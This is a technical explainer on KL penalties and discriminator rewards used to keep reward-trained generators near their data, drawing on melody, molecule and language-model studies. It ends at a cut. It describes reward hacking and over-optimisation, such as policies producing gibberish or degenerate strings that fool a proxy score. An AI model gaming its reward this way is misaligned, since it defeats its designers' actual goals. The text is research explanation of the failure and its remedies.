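# Keeping a reward-trained generative model close to its data: KL penalties, discriminator rewards and over-optimisation

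## How reward training pulls a generator away from its data, and two ways to hold it back

A generative model learns a probability distribution from examples, such as melodies, molecules, sentences or pictures, and produces new items by sampling from it. The model reproduces whatever is common in its examples, which is often not quite what its developers want. A chemist may need molecules with a particular property, and the maker of a chatbot needs helpful answers rather than typical web text. Many developers therefore add a second stage of training that uses reinforcement learning (RL), or learning from rewards. The model generates samples, a scoring function grades them, and RL makes the high-scoring samples more likely.

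The score used in this second stage only approximates what the developers want. When training pushes strongly for a higher score, the model drifts away from its original training data and begins to exploit flaws in the scoring function. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training chatbots with human ratings, lists some of the symptoms in language models: repeated text, sudden switches of language, too many special characters, and mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in wildly wrong answers.

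Most remedies add a term to the training that pulls the model back. One kind penalises divergence from a frozen copy of the original model, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. According to Lambert, most systems trained on human feedback still use this penalty as of 2026. The other kind trains a second network, a discriminator, to tell real data from generated samples, and rewards the generator for samples that look real. The two methods are closely related mathematically, but the first measures drift from the original model and the second measures drift from real data, and they fail in different ways.

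### From imitation to reward

A sequence generator produces one token at a time, such as a note, a character or a fragment of a word. At each step, the generator assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. The probability π(y) of a whole sequence y = (y_1, …, y_T) is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens.

Pre-training adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to make real sequences as probable as possible. This is maximum likelihood, and its objective is

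max over θ of E_{y ~ data} [ Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | y_1, …, y_(t−1)) ]

where E stands for an average, here over the training data. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, use a version of this formula to pre-train a model that accompanies melodies with chords.

Maximum likelihood pre-training always has the model continue a real sequence, but when it generates, it must continue its own output, including any mistakes. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes how this mismatch, called exposure bias, grows worse as sequences get longer. Wu and colleagues add that composed scores seldom contain wrong notes followed by a recovery, so a model trained on them has few examples of recovery to learn from. Reward training removes the mismatch, whatever the reward measures, because it trains the model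 on its own samples.

To apply RL, Yu and colleagues treat the generator as a decision-maker, or policy. The state is the sequence of tokens so far, the action is the next token, and a reward r(y) usually arrives only when the sequence is complete. The goal is to maximise E_{y ~ π}[r(y)], the average reward of the policy's samples. Ordinary gradient methods stumble here because tokens are discrete: nobody can make a note or a word slightly different in order to see whether the score improves. The classic way around this is the REINFORCE algorithm, which rests on one identity:

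∇_θ E_{y ~ π_θ}[r(y)] = E_{y ~ π_θ}[ r(y) ∇_θ log π_θ(y) ]

The identity holds because the gradient of π(y) equals π(y) times the gradient of log π(y). The algorithm samples some sequences, scores them, and shifts the parameters to raise the log-probability of each sequence in proportion to its score. The scoring function needs no gradient, so it can be a chemistry program, a set of musical rules or a neural network. Engineers normally subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average over recent samples, so that above-average sequences become more likely and below-average ones less likely. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, explain that this makes the gradient estimate less noisy without biasing it. The algorithms now in common use build on this method. PPO limits how far one update can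 move the policy, and GRPO takes its baseline from a group of samples for the same prompt.

Neither side of the identity contains the original data. Pre-training supplies the starting point, and after that only the reward determines how the policy changes.

### Why reward alone collapses the generator

The average reward, Σ π(y) r(y), weights each output's reward by its probability under the policy. This average can't exceed the highest reward, so the policy maximises it by putting all its probability on the top-scoring output. If several outputs tie for the top score, any way of splitting all the probability among them is optimal.

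Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They cite losses of fluency and variety in systems for translation, summarisation, story generation, video captioning, dialogue and programming. They distinguish it from poor exploration and a badly chosen reward, two problems that often accompany it. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training sampled every sequence, the optimum would still be a model that repeats the sentence with the highest reward.

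For some tasks, it can be reasonable for a model to produce only the best output. A user who wants a translation, for example, usually wants just one. Korbak and colleagues argue that even then a full distribution is useful, because it shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most probable output is often poor. A designer who values variety cannot express it in a reward that scores one sample at a time. The earlier paper on distribution matching gives the example of a requirement that half of all generated texts mention women, which no single text can meet or violate.

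Collapse does more damage when the reward is a proxy. The true reward is what the designers want, and the proxy reward is the score that training maximises. The proxy can be written as the true reward plus an error. The output with the highest proxy reward is then likely to have a large positive error, and that error tends to be larger when the search covers more candidates. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 sequences of twenty tokens, so any collection of ratings covers only a tiny fraction of them. The ratings are also noisy. Korbak and colleagues note that annotators agreed with one another 68% of the time in one well-known study of human feedback and 72% in another.

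If a classifier of offensive language supplies the reward, a policy that maximises it may end up producing one meaningless string of words that the classifier rates as perfectly inoffensive. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a flaw in the proxy reward. Over-optimisation is the gradual form, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward rises at first and then falls. Researchers have measured this rise and fall in language models.

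### KL divergence in both directions

To hold the policy near its starting point, one needs a measure of how far it has moved. The KL divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q is

KL(P||Q) = Σ_y P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) ) = E_{y ~ P}[ log P(y) − log Q(y) ]

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when P and Q are equal and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, which has practical consequences and means it is not a true distance, although people often call it one.

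The reverse KL divergence from a frozen reference model, KL(π||π_ref), averages over the policy's samples. It is therefore high when the policy often produces outputs that the reference model rarely does, and low when the policy merely drops some outputs and keeps the most typical. For example, if π_ref has only three possible outputs, with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, a policy that produces only the most common one has a reverse KL of log(1/0.90), or only about 0.1 nats, even though it has lost all variety. A policy that produces only the rarest one has a reverse KL of log(1/0.01), or about 4.6 nats.

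The forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref||π), averages over the reference model's samples instead. It is infinite for both of those policies, because each gives zero probability to outputs that the reference model sometimes produces. Minimising forward KL thus tends to spread a model over the whole target distribution, while minimising reverse KL allows it to concentrate on a part.

Pre-training and the usual reward-training penalty use KL divergence in opposite directions. Lambert shows that maximum likelihood minimises the forward KL from the data to the model, because this divergence is the ordinary training loss minus the entropy of the data, which doesn't depend on the model's parameters. A pre-trained model therefore tends to cover its data broadly. Reward training normally penalises the reverse KL, partly because it is easy to compute. The policy generates a sample, the policy and the reference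 model each assign it a log-probability, and the difference estimates the divergence.

There is also some evidence that KL divergence tracks drift that matters in practice. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which a model's loss of earlier skills correlated strongly with its KL divergence from the initial model (R² = 0.96), even though the researchers measured the divergence only on the new task. They used forward KL divergence, so the result does not necessarily apply to the penalty.

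### The KL penalty and its optimum

Reward training with a KL penalty maximises

J(π) = E_{y ~ π}[r(y)] − β KL(π||π_ref)

where the coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty. This has the same effect as replacing the reward of each sample with r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The best possible policy has an exact formula, which takes a few lines to derive. Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising

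E_{y ~ π}[ log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − r(y)/β ]

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescaling so that the total is one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Taking logarithms gives log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β = log π*(y) + log Z. Substituting this into the quantity to minimise gives KL(π||π*) − log Z. Since log Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when its two distributions are equal, the optimum is π*.

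At the optimum, two outputs with equal rewards keep the relative frequencies they had in the reference model, so the policy need not collapse even when many outputs are equally good. An output with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, whatever its reward. The optimum approaches the reference model as β grows and the collapsed policy as β shrinks towards zero. Even a small positive β can leave the optimum close to collapse, as *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues for reasoning tasks.

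Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, the factor exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. For example, if r(y) is the logarithm of the probability that a text y is inoffensive, and β is 1, then exp(r(y)) is that probability, and π* is the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive. RL with a KL penalty amounts to variational inference, which approximates a posterior by the closest distribution a given network can represent.

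This reading is useful because it separates two failures that look alike from outside. The target may be wrong, because the reward or β is wrong, or training may fail to reach a correct target. Korbak and colleagues also argue that RL is the wrong framework for the whole problem, since reward maximisation without a KL term degenerates, while some non-RL methods that minimise a divergence work well. They concede that their account offers little help in choosing β and does not explain why other researchers found that reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training.

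In Bayesian terms, β sets how strongly the reward counts as evidence. At β = 0.1, the factor is exp(r(y)) raised to the tenth power, as if ten independent observations had each given the same evidence. But the evidence comes from only one scoring function, so any error in its score for an output also counts ten times.

### A worked example

If the common, uncommon and rare outputs in the earlier example have rewards of 0, 1 and 5, their weights before rescaling at β = 1 are 0.90, 0.09 × e ≈ 0.245 and 0.01 × e^5 ≈ 1.484. These add up to about 2.63, so the rare output's probability rises from 1% to about 56%. At β = 2 the exponents halve, and it rises only to about 10%.

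| Setting | Common output | Uncommon output | Rare output | Average proxy reward | Average true reward if the rare output is worth 0 | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 76.9% | 12.7% | 10.4% | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| β = 1 | 34.2% | 9.3% | 56.5% | 2.92 | 0.09 | 1.95 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.3% | 99.3% | 4.97 | 0.003 | 4.53 |

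If the reward of 5 is correct, the rare output is a real discovery and the stronger penalty loses a lot of reward. At β = 2 the policy produces it only one time in ten, and the average reward is 0.65 out of a possible 5. The designers would do better with β = 1 or lower.

If the reward of 5 is an error and the rare output is gibberish with a true reward of 0, a model trained with β = 1 produces gibberish more than half the time. At β = 2, gibberish is less frequent but still ten times as common as before training. As β falls from infinity to 2, the average true reward rises slightly. It returns almost to its starting value at β = 1, then falls nearly to zero as β decreases further. The proxy reward keeps rising even as the true reward falls, which is over-optimisation. If the rare output were harmful, with a true reward of −5, even β = 2 would make the model worse than the reference, with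 an average true reward of about −0.39 against 0.04.

The first five columns are the same in both stories. The optimum depends on the rewards as given, so it is the same whether a reward reflects a real discovery or a scoring mistake. Choosing β therefore requires judging how far to trust the proxy, based on evidence from outside the formula, such as checks by people or a better scoring function used only for evaluation. β is also meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β.

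If the rare output were ten times rarer, an extra reward of β × log 10, or 2.3 at β = 1, would restore its former weight. A scoring function that makes large errors on strange inputs can therefore overcome a very low reference probability.

### A discriminator as an anchor to the data

The KL penalty measures the generator's drift from an imperfect model of the data. That model may give some probability to garbled outputs that never occur in the data, and reward training can then multiply that probability. A discriminator can instead compare the generator's outputs with the data themselves.

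Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the idea as a way of training generators from scratch. The discriminator D takes a sample and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the sample is real. It trains on an equal mixture of real and generated samples, and maximises

E_{y ~ data}[log D(y)] + E_{y ~ π}[log(1 − D(y))]

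For any single output y, the contribution to this sum is p_data(y) log D(y) + π(y) log(1 − D(y)), where p_data(y) is the output's probability in the real data. Setting the derivative with respect to D(y) to zero gives p_data(y)/D(y) = π(y)/(1 − D(y)), and hence the optimal discriminator:

D*(y) = p_data(y) / (p_data(y) + π(y))

D* is 0.5 where the generator matches the data, falls towards 0 for outputs it produces too often, and rises towards 1 for outputs it produces too rarely. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that a generator trained against this optimum minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69.

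The link to the KL penalty appears once one takes the log-odds of the optimal discriminator. Because D*/(1 − D*) equals p_data/π,

E_{y ~ π}[ log( D*(y) / (1 − D*(y)) ) ] = E_{y ~ π}[ log p_data(y) − log π(y) ] = −KL(π||p_data)

*Amortised MAP Inference for Image Super-resolution* (Sønderby, Caballero and colleagues, 2016) proves this for a network that sharpens images. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) gives the corresponding result for agents that learn from demonstrations. Adding β times the log-odds to the task reward makes the policy maximise E[r] − β KL(π||p_data). The optimal policy is then given by the formula derived above, with p_data in place of π_ref.

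Anchoring to the data instead of the reference model changes which errors the anchor can prevent. If the rare output in the worked example is an artefact of the reference model and p_data is zero for it, an ideal log-odds reward would exclude it, however high its proxy reward. The KL penalty would let it rise to 56%. But if the output occurs in the real data one time in a hundred and the scoring function overrates it, the data anchor also lets it rise to 56%. Real data can include bad outputs, and matching the data does not protect against a scoring function that overrates them.

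### How strongly each anchor pulls

Designers do not always use the log-odds. Wu and colleagues reward their accompanist with −log(1 − D), and Ghasemipour and colleagues analyse an imitation reward of log D, which they call GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning). The log-odds are the sum of these two expressions, but each behaves quite differently on its own.

If an output has probability 0.0001 in the data but the policy produces it with probability 0.1, a thousand times too often, the optimal discriminator returns about 0.001 for it. Using the log-odds as the reward gives about −6.9, a heavy penalty. The reward −log(1 − D) cannot go below zero, so it only falls from 0.69, its value for an output at the right frequency, to about 0.001.

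| Output's frequency under the policy | D* | log(D/(1 − D)) | log D | −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times too high | 0.001 | −6.9 | −6.9 | 0.001 |
| Correct | 0.5 | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 times too low | 0.999 | 6.9 | −0.001 | 6.9 |

A policy that stops matching the data and produces a single odd output thus loses at most 0.69 per sample under −log(1 − D), multiplied by the weight the designer has chosen. If the odd output earns several points more task reward, the gain outweighs this loss, and the discriminator reward fails to keep the policy close to the data.

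The three-output example shows how much worse −log(1 − D) can be than the log-odds at keeping the policy close to the data. Suppose the outputs have data frequencies of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and rewards of 0, 1 and 5, the adversarial reward has a weight of 1, and the discriminator is always optimal. Training settles where every output that the policy still produces has the same total reward. The rare output settles at 56% with the log-odds, as before, but at about 99% with −log(1 − D). Because −log(1 − D) is never negative, the rare output's total cannot fall below 5, so the other outputs' totals must also reach at least 5. The common output has a reward of 0, so it needs an adversarial reward of at least 5, which it gets only after its frequency has dropped from 90% to about 0.6%.

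−log(1 − D) does give large bonuses for neglected outputs, which favours variety. But the policy receives such a bonus only when it samples the neglected output, which happens less often as the output becomes rarer. A designer who uses this expression has to keep its weight in proportion to the task reward or limit the task reward itself. The log-odds and log D avoid this weakness, but a few samples that the discriminator rejects with near certainty can dominate an update.

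### When the discriminator is itself a proxy

These calculations assume an optimal discriminator. A real one is a neural network trained on a finite set of examples, so its output only estimates the optimal discriminator's. The KL penalty avoids this problem because the policy and the reference model both give exact log-probabilities for any sequence.

The theory can break down before training has made any progress. Sønderby and colleagues point out that real and generated images probably occupy thin regions of the space of all possible images, and that these regions may not overlap. Many different discriminators then separate the two perfectly, and the ratio p_data/π, on which the derivation rests, has no useful value at these images. They added random noise to both real and generated images so that the two distributions overlap.

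A policy can exploit a discriminator just as it can any other scoring function. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to imitate GPT-5-Chat's answers, with a discriminator's score as the reward. In one run they trained the discriminator on the student model's early answers and then froze it. After around 300 steps, the student was producing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. When they kept training the discriminator alongside the student, they saw no such failure over thousands of steps. A frozen discriminator is a fixed proxy reward, so the policy can keep exploiting any error it finds. If the discriminator continues to train, each exploit soon appears among its examples of generated text, and it can learn to score that exploit lower.

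Continuing to train the discriminator has its own drawback, because the reward changes whenever the policy does. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a teacher that gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, and a student that does the reverse. The ideal discriminator scores A higher than B by log 16, about 2.77. Once the student gives both answers equally often, the gap is log 4, about 1.39, and when it matches the teacher the gap is zero. A discriminator that trains only on the student's latest answers may also stop recognising mistakes the student no longer makes but could make again.

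Ma and colleagues therefore filled half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from earlier in training. Averaged over their tests, the resulting students scored 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points higher than those trained with fresh comparisons alone, and the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once instead of six times. Their policy update also kept a KL penalty to a frozen reference model, so the gain came from improving the discriminator with that penalty already in place.

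## Melodies and molecules trained with a KL penalty: Sequence Tutor

*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017) was the first paper to use a KL penalty to improve a pre-trained neural network that generates sequences. The method worked well on melodies, but on molecules the policy found exploits that the penalty did not stop. Korbak and colleagues cite both this paper and a later one, in which Jaques and others trained dialogue systems on implicit human preferences, as forerunners of their own work on language models.

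### A penalty borrowed from control theory

Control theory studies how to steer a system, such as a robot arm, at the lowest cost. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, Todorov considered systems that move at random when left alone, and let the controller rescale the probability of each possible next state. The control cost is the KL divergence of the steered probabilities from the unsteered ones. Todorov interprets this divergence as the average penalty per step, where the penalty for each next state is the logarithm of the factor by which control has raised that state's probability.

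Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, named this class of problems KL control and applied the divergence to whole trajectories. Their optimum is the closed-form one derived above, with the uncontrolled system as the reference and a negative cost as the reward. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2010), in *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*, instead measured divergence from a prior policy, which they replaced with the newest policy after every round. This limits the size of each step, but over many rounds the policy can still move arbitrarily far from the original prior. Jaques and colleagues kept the prior fixed to preserve what the network had learned from data.

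### The set-up

Jaques and colleagues extracted single-voice melodies from 30,000 songs in MIDI format, which stores music as notes rather than sound. They trained a small LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network, to predict the next note in these melodies. The melodies it generated were dull and sometimes dissonant, with many rests and long runs of the same note.

Jaques and colleagues wrote reward rules inspired by a textbook on melodic composition. A melody should stay in key, start on the tonic (the home note of the key), resolve its leaps, play and repeat short motifs, and have a single highest and a single lowest note. The rules subtracted 100 points for each excessively repeated note but added only 3, at the end of the melody, for a unique highest or lowest note. The researchers call the rules an incomplete measure of success, so they wanted the data to keep some influence.

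Training maximises

E_{y ~ π}[r(y)]/c − KL(π||π_ref)

where π_ref is a frozen copy of the LSTM. Multiplying by c turns this into the usual objective, so c plays the part of β. For melodies they used c = 0.5, at which the 100-point penalty weighs as much as 200 nats of divergence and the 3-point bonus as much as 6. No preference of the reference model for repeated notes could survive a penalty of that size.

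### Three ways to train the policy

Sequence Tutor uses Q-learning, in which a network estimates the total reward that will follow from each possible next note. After every note, training moves the estimate for that note towards the reward just received plus the best estimated value at the next step.

The simplest variant adds the reference model's log-probability to the reward, so that each note a in context s earns log π_ref(a|s) + r(s, a)/c. This supplies only half of the KL penalty, because

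−KL(π||π_ref) = E_{y ~ π}[log π_ref(y)] − E_{y ~ π}[log π(y)]

and the second term, the policy's entropy, is missing. Entropy is high when the policy spreads its probability widely. Suppose two notes earn the same reward and lead to equally good continuations, and the reference model plays them 60% and 40% of the time. With the full penalty, the best policy keeps the 60:40 split. With the log-probability alone, it always plays the first note. To get varied melodies from this variant, Jaques and colleagues sampled notes in proportion to the exponential of their Q-values after training, although the training itself had assumed that the policy always takes the best note.

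The second variant, Ψ-learning, generalises an algorithm by Rawlik and colleagues and includes the entropy term. Its network learns a value Ψ for each note, and the policy plays notes with probability proportional to exp(Ψ). The training target becomes

log π_ref(a|s) + r(s, a)/c + γ log Σ_a′ exp Ψ(s′, a′)

where s′ is the melody after note a, and γ discounts the future. The last term replaces the best next value with a soft maximum that counts every continuation, so the policy gains from keeping several good options open.

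G-learning, the third variant, has the same objective, but its network learns only a correction G. The policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(G). With perfect training, Ψ-learning and G-learning would reach the same policy.

None of the variants optimised the stated objective exactly. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, a reward ten notes later counts for about a thousandth of its value, and the penalty on later notes is discounted in the same way.

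### What happened to the melodies

Jaques and colleagues generated 100,000 melodies from each model and checked them against the rules.

| Measure | Original LSTM | Q-learning | Ψ-learning | G-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excessively repeated notes | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes out of key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Melodies starting on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
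| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Melodies with a unique highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |

The heavily penalised fault almost vanished, but melodies with a unique highest note became rarer. Jaques and colleagues attribute the decline to the small reward for such notes. The steep discount on future rewards probably contributed, since a bonus at the end of the melody hardly affected the choice of earlier notes.

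Sequence Tutor also reports results for a policy trained on the music rules alone. The reference model gave that policy's notes an average log-probability of −3.65, which corresponds to a probability of about one in 38. There were 38 possible actions at each step, so the reference model predicted the policy's melodies no better than a uniform guess. All three anchored variants stayed above that log-probability over three million training steps.

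G-learning had the highest log-probability and a slightly lower music reward. Jaques and colleagues suggest that this compromise explains its poorer results on the rules. The comparison illustrates the trade-off between data and reward only roughly, because G-learning and Ψ-learning used the same c and differed only in how they trained. Changing c tests the trade-off directly, and a larger c raised the log-probability of every variant. The researchers settled on 0.5 because they thought the resulting melodies sounded better.

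A high average log-probability also did not preserve some basic features of the data. The original LSTM almost never played out of key, but more than a quarter of G-learning's notes were out of key. G-learning's melodies were also chaotic and contained runs of repeated notes, which the reference model strongly favours. Such high-probability notes can keep the average high even when the other notes are badly wrong.

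In a listening test, participants on the crowdsourcing website Amazon Mechanical Turk gave 192 ratings comparing pairs of melodies. They preferred all three variants to the original LSTM (p < 0.001). Q-learning and Ψ-learning also beat G-learning and did not differ significantly from each other, so the missing entropy term did no audible harm. The test did not include the policy trained on rules alone, so it supports combining the rules with the anchor but does not show how much the anchor contributed.

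### Molecules made of "N" and carbon

In the second experiment, Jaques and colleagues trained a similar LSTM on molecules written as SMILES strings, in which letters stand for atoms and other symbols for bonds, branches and rings. Amphetamine, for example, is CC(N)Cc1ccccc1. Only about a third of the strings the LSTM generated were valid molecules.

The reward combined validity, ease of synthesis, a drug-likeness score called QED, and logP, which measures how readily a molecule dissolves in octanol, an oily alcohol, rather than in water. The policy soon exploited this reward by repeatedly producing the one-letter string "N" (ammonia) or long chains of carbon, "CCCCC…", whose logP was unrealistically high. The researchers then added explicit penalties for any string that was shorter than the shortest one in the training data or had a longer run of carbon than any string there.

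The KL term did not stop these exploits because it penalises strings only for being unlikely under the reference model, so it gives little protection against exploits that the model already produces often. A policy that always produces the same string y has a reverse KL of log(1/π_ref(y)). At c = 2.85, the value used for molecules, this is a penalty of about 6.6 reward points if the reference model produces y one time in ten, and about 39 points if it produces y one time in a million.

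Jaques and colleagues report that carbon is "highly likely" under their reference model, so each further carbon in a chain adds little to the divergence while raising logP. They give no probability for "N", but producing it takes only two choices, the letter and the end of the string, whereas a typical drug takes dozens. Their cut-offs imply that the data contained no strings this extreme, but a network that predicts one character at a time can still assign a fair probability to an unseen string made of likely characters.

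After the penalties had ruled out the extremes, Ψ-learning produced these results:

| Measure | Original LSTM | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Valid strings | 30.3% | 35.8% |
| Mean logP | 2.07 | 4.21 |
| Mean drug-likeness (QED) | 0.678 | 0.417 |
| Mean penalty for difficult synthesis | −2.77 | −1.79 |

The policy still drifted towards simple molecules rich in carbon. These are more likely to be valid, are easier to make and have higher logP, so they scored well on most of the reward even as QED, another part of it, fell by more than a third. Jaques and colleagues proposed giving QED more weight and refining the other rewards. Either change would improve the proxy reward but leave the KL penalty unchanged.

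### REINVENT

Olivecrona, Blaschke and colleagues (2017), at the drug company AstraZeneca, wanted to avoid both the hand-written penalties and the overly simple molecules. Their method, described in *Molecular De-Novo Design through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, became known as REINVENT. Its reference model was much stronger than Sequence Tutor's. It was a larger recurrent network trained on 1.5 million molecules from the public database ChEMBL, and 94% of the strings it generated were valid.

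REINVENT gives each molecule y a target log-probability,

log P_aug(y) = log π_ref(y) + σ S(y)

where S is the score and σ its weight. Training reduces the squared difference between this target and log π(y), averaged over molecules that the policy has just generated. This looks unlike a KL penalty but amounts to the same thing. For one sampled molecule, reducing the squared error moves the parameters in the direction

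[ σ S(y) + log π_ref(y) − log π(y) ] ∇_θ log π_θ(y)

The bracket is the score minus that sample's contribution to the reverse KL. By the REINFORCE identity, the average of these steps points uphill on E[σS] − KL(π||π_ref), which is the Sequence Tutor objective with β = 1/σ. (The entropy term creates no extra gradient, because the average of ∇ log π over the policy's own samples is zero.)

Olivecrona and colleagues tested the method by training a model to generate molecules without sulphur. A valid molecule scored 1 if it had no sulphur and −1 if it had any, and an invalid string scored 0. They compared REINVENT with REINFORCE trained on the score alone, and with a version of REINFORCE that added the reference log-probability to the reward but had no entropy term.

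| Measure | Reference model | REINVENT | Score only | Score plus log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid strings | 94% | 95% | 98% | 98% |
| Without sulphur | 66% | 98% | 98% | 92% |
| Mean molecular weight | 371 | 367 | 585 | 232 |
| Mean computed logP | 3.36 | 3.37 | 11.3 | 3.05 |
| Mean number of rotatable bonds | 5.4 | 5.4 | 30.0 | 2.8 |

Training on the score alone led to long carbon chains, which are valid and free of sulphur. Adding the log-probability removed the chains, because this reference model gave them very low probability, but the policy then generated smaller, simpler molecules. Every extra character lowers a string's log-probability, and without the entropy term nothing offsets that. REINVENT's full penalty removed the sulphur and left the other average properties almost unchanged. At σ = 2, the closed-form optimum would make about 99% of the valid molecules sulphur-free,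 and REINVENT reached 98%.

The two projects had different results with carbon chains. Olivecrona and colleagues had a better reference model, but also a score that could never exceed 1, whereas logP keeps rising as a carbon chain grows. Comparing the projects cannot separate these two possible causes, though both are consistent with the arithmetic of the penalty.

### How much score outweighs an unlikely molecule

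Another of their experiments shows how a high score can offset a low reference probability. The researchers removed the painkiller celecoxib and its close relatives from the training data, then trained REINVENT to generate molecules similar to celecoxib. The drug's log-probability was −19.2 under the reference model trained on the reduced data, compared with −12.7 under the original. With σ = 15, REINVENT still found celecoxib after 400 steps.

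By the end of training, celecoxib and a version of it without one methyl group each made up about a third of the output. The second molecule had a lower score but a higher log-probability, −15.2. Adding σS to each log-probability gives −4.2 for celecoxib and −4.1 for the other molecule, so the theory predicts that the policy will produce the two about equally often.

Even so, reward training does not fully fill the reference model's gaps. In a third task, the score was a molecule's predicted activity at a dopamine receptor. Removing the known active molecules from the reference model's training data made it about three times less likely to generate active molecules from a held-out set. After reward training, the policy built on this model was still about three times less likely to generate them than a policy built on the full data. Yet the predictor rated 96% and 97% of the two policies'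 molecules as active, so the proxy reward barely reflected the difference.

### Later use in drug design

*Generative Active Learning for Molecular Design with REINVENT* describes REINVENT as a de facto industry standard, in use in most of AstraZeneca's drug discovery programmes. *On the Selectivity of Generative Models in Structure-Based Drug Design* (2026) still uses the 2017 formula, with its prior-likelihood term, to design molecules that bind to one protein but not to others.

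The weight on the score has grown much larger. In *Reinvent 4*, Loeffler, He and colleagues (2024) give a default σ of 128 for scores between 0 and 1, which corresponds to a β of about 0.008. A perfect score can then offset a reference probability about 10^55 times lower. In a demonstration, they rewarded molecules several times heavier than ordinary drugs, and the policy learned to make them although their average log-probability under the reference model was below −75. When they reversed the reward after 500 rounds, the policy returned to small molecules within about 50 more rounds. At this setting, the reference model does little to limit how far a high score can move the policy.

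Users have added other safeguards. During training, Reinvent 4's diversity filter records the core structure, or scaffold, of each molecule and gives a score of zero once a scaffold has appeared too often, so repeating a successful molecule is eventually no longer rewarded. The drug discovery company Evotec uses such a filter in its own version to keep the model from producing only a narrow range of molecules, according to *Applying Deep-Learning-Driven De Novo Design to Hit Identification*.

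*ACEGEN* (2024) tested REINVENT's components separately. Linking the policy to the reference model raised the share of molecules that passed basic chemistry filters, but lowered the scores somewhat. *REINFORCE-ING Chemical Language Models for Drug Discovery* (Thomas, Bou and colleagues, 2025) argued that REINVENT is hard to tune because σ changes both how strongly the policy is tied to the reference model and how steep the reward is. It compared two replacements on 23 design tasks. Adding the reference log-probability to the reward increased the share of acceptable molecules by up to about 12% but reduced diversity by up to about 20%. A separate KL term increased the share by up to about 18% and diversity by up to about 12%. Both slightly reduced the best scores.

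The loss of diversity fits the earlier results for a log-probability reward without an entropy term. The KL term also differed in using the forward KL, which penalises a policy for giving too little probability to options that the reference model supports. The experiment cannot show which of the two differences mattered more.

Thomas and colleagues also found that tuning REINVENT's settings for the benchmark raised its score but made its molecules less likely to pass their chemistry filters. The summed score of the best molecules rose from 15.7 with the standard settings to 17.4 with the tuned ones, out of 23, while the share of molecules that passed fell from about 64% on average to about 30%. The anchor's formula was the same in both cases, so having an anchor was not enough to guarantee sensible chemistry.

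A chemically plausible molecule can still score well only because the predictor is inaccurate. Medina and Janet (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models*, ran Reinvent 4 with an activity predictor trained on only 800 molecules and checked the results with a second predictor trained on about 36,000. The first predictor's scores rose strongly during training, while the second's did not. The first predictor overestimated activity by about 0.9 units on average, and the gap widened as training continued. This is the pattern expected from over-optimisation, but the evidence is indirect because the second predictor is also a model.

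Medina and Janet kept the prior-likelihood term but gave less weight in each update to molecules about which the activity predictor was uncertain. This raised the proportion of apparent successes that the second predictor confirmed from 0.5 to 0.75, and nearly doubled their number. The weighting adds information that the prior-likelihood term lacks, because the reference model's probability reflects how ordinary a molecule is, not whether the activity predictor is right about it.

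## Molecules trained with a discriminator reward: ORGAN

REINVENT measures how ordinary a molecule is by its probability under a frozen reference model. In the same year, Guimaraes, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues (2017), in *Objective-Reinforced Generative Adversarial Networks (ORGAN) for Sequence Generation Models*, instead tried to keep the generator close to its data with a discriminator that compares generated molecules with real ones throughout training. They reported that ORGAN improved the chosen chemical properties while keeping the samples varied. Their evidence for variety is reasonable for melodies but weak for molecules. In a later benchmark, ORGAN matched its training data far worse than a network trained by maximum likelihood alone.

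### How SeqGAN gives credit to each token

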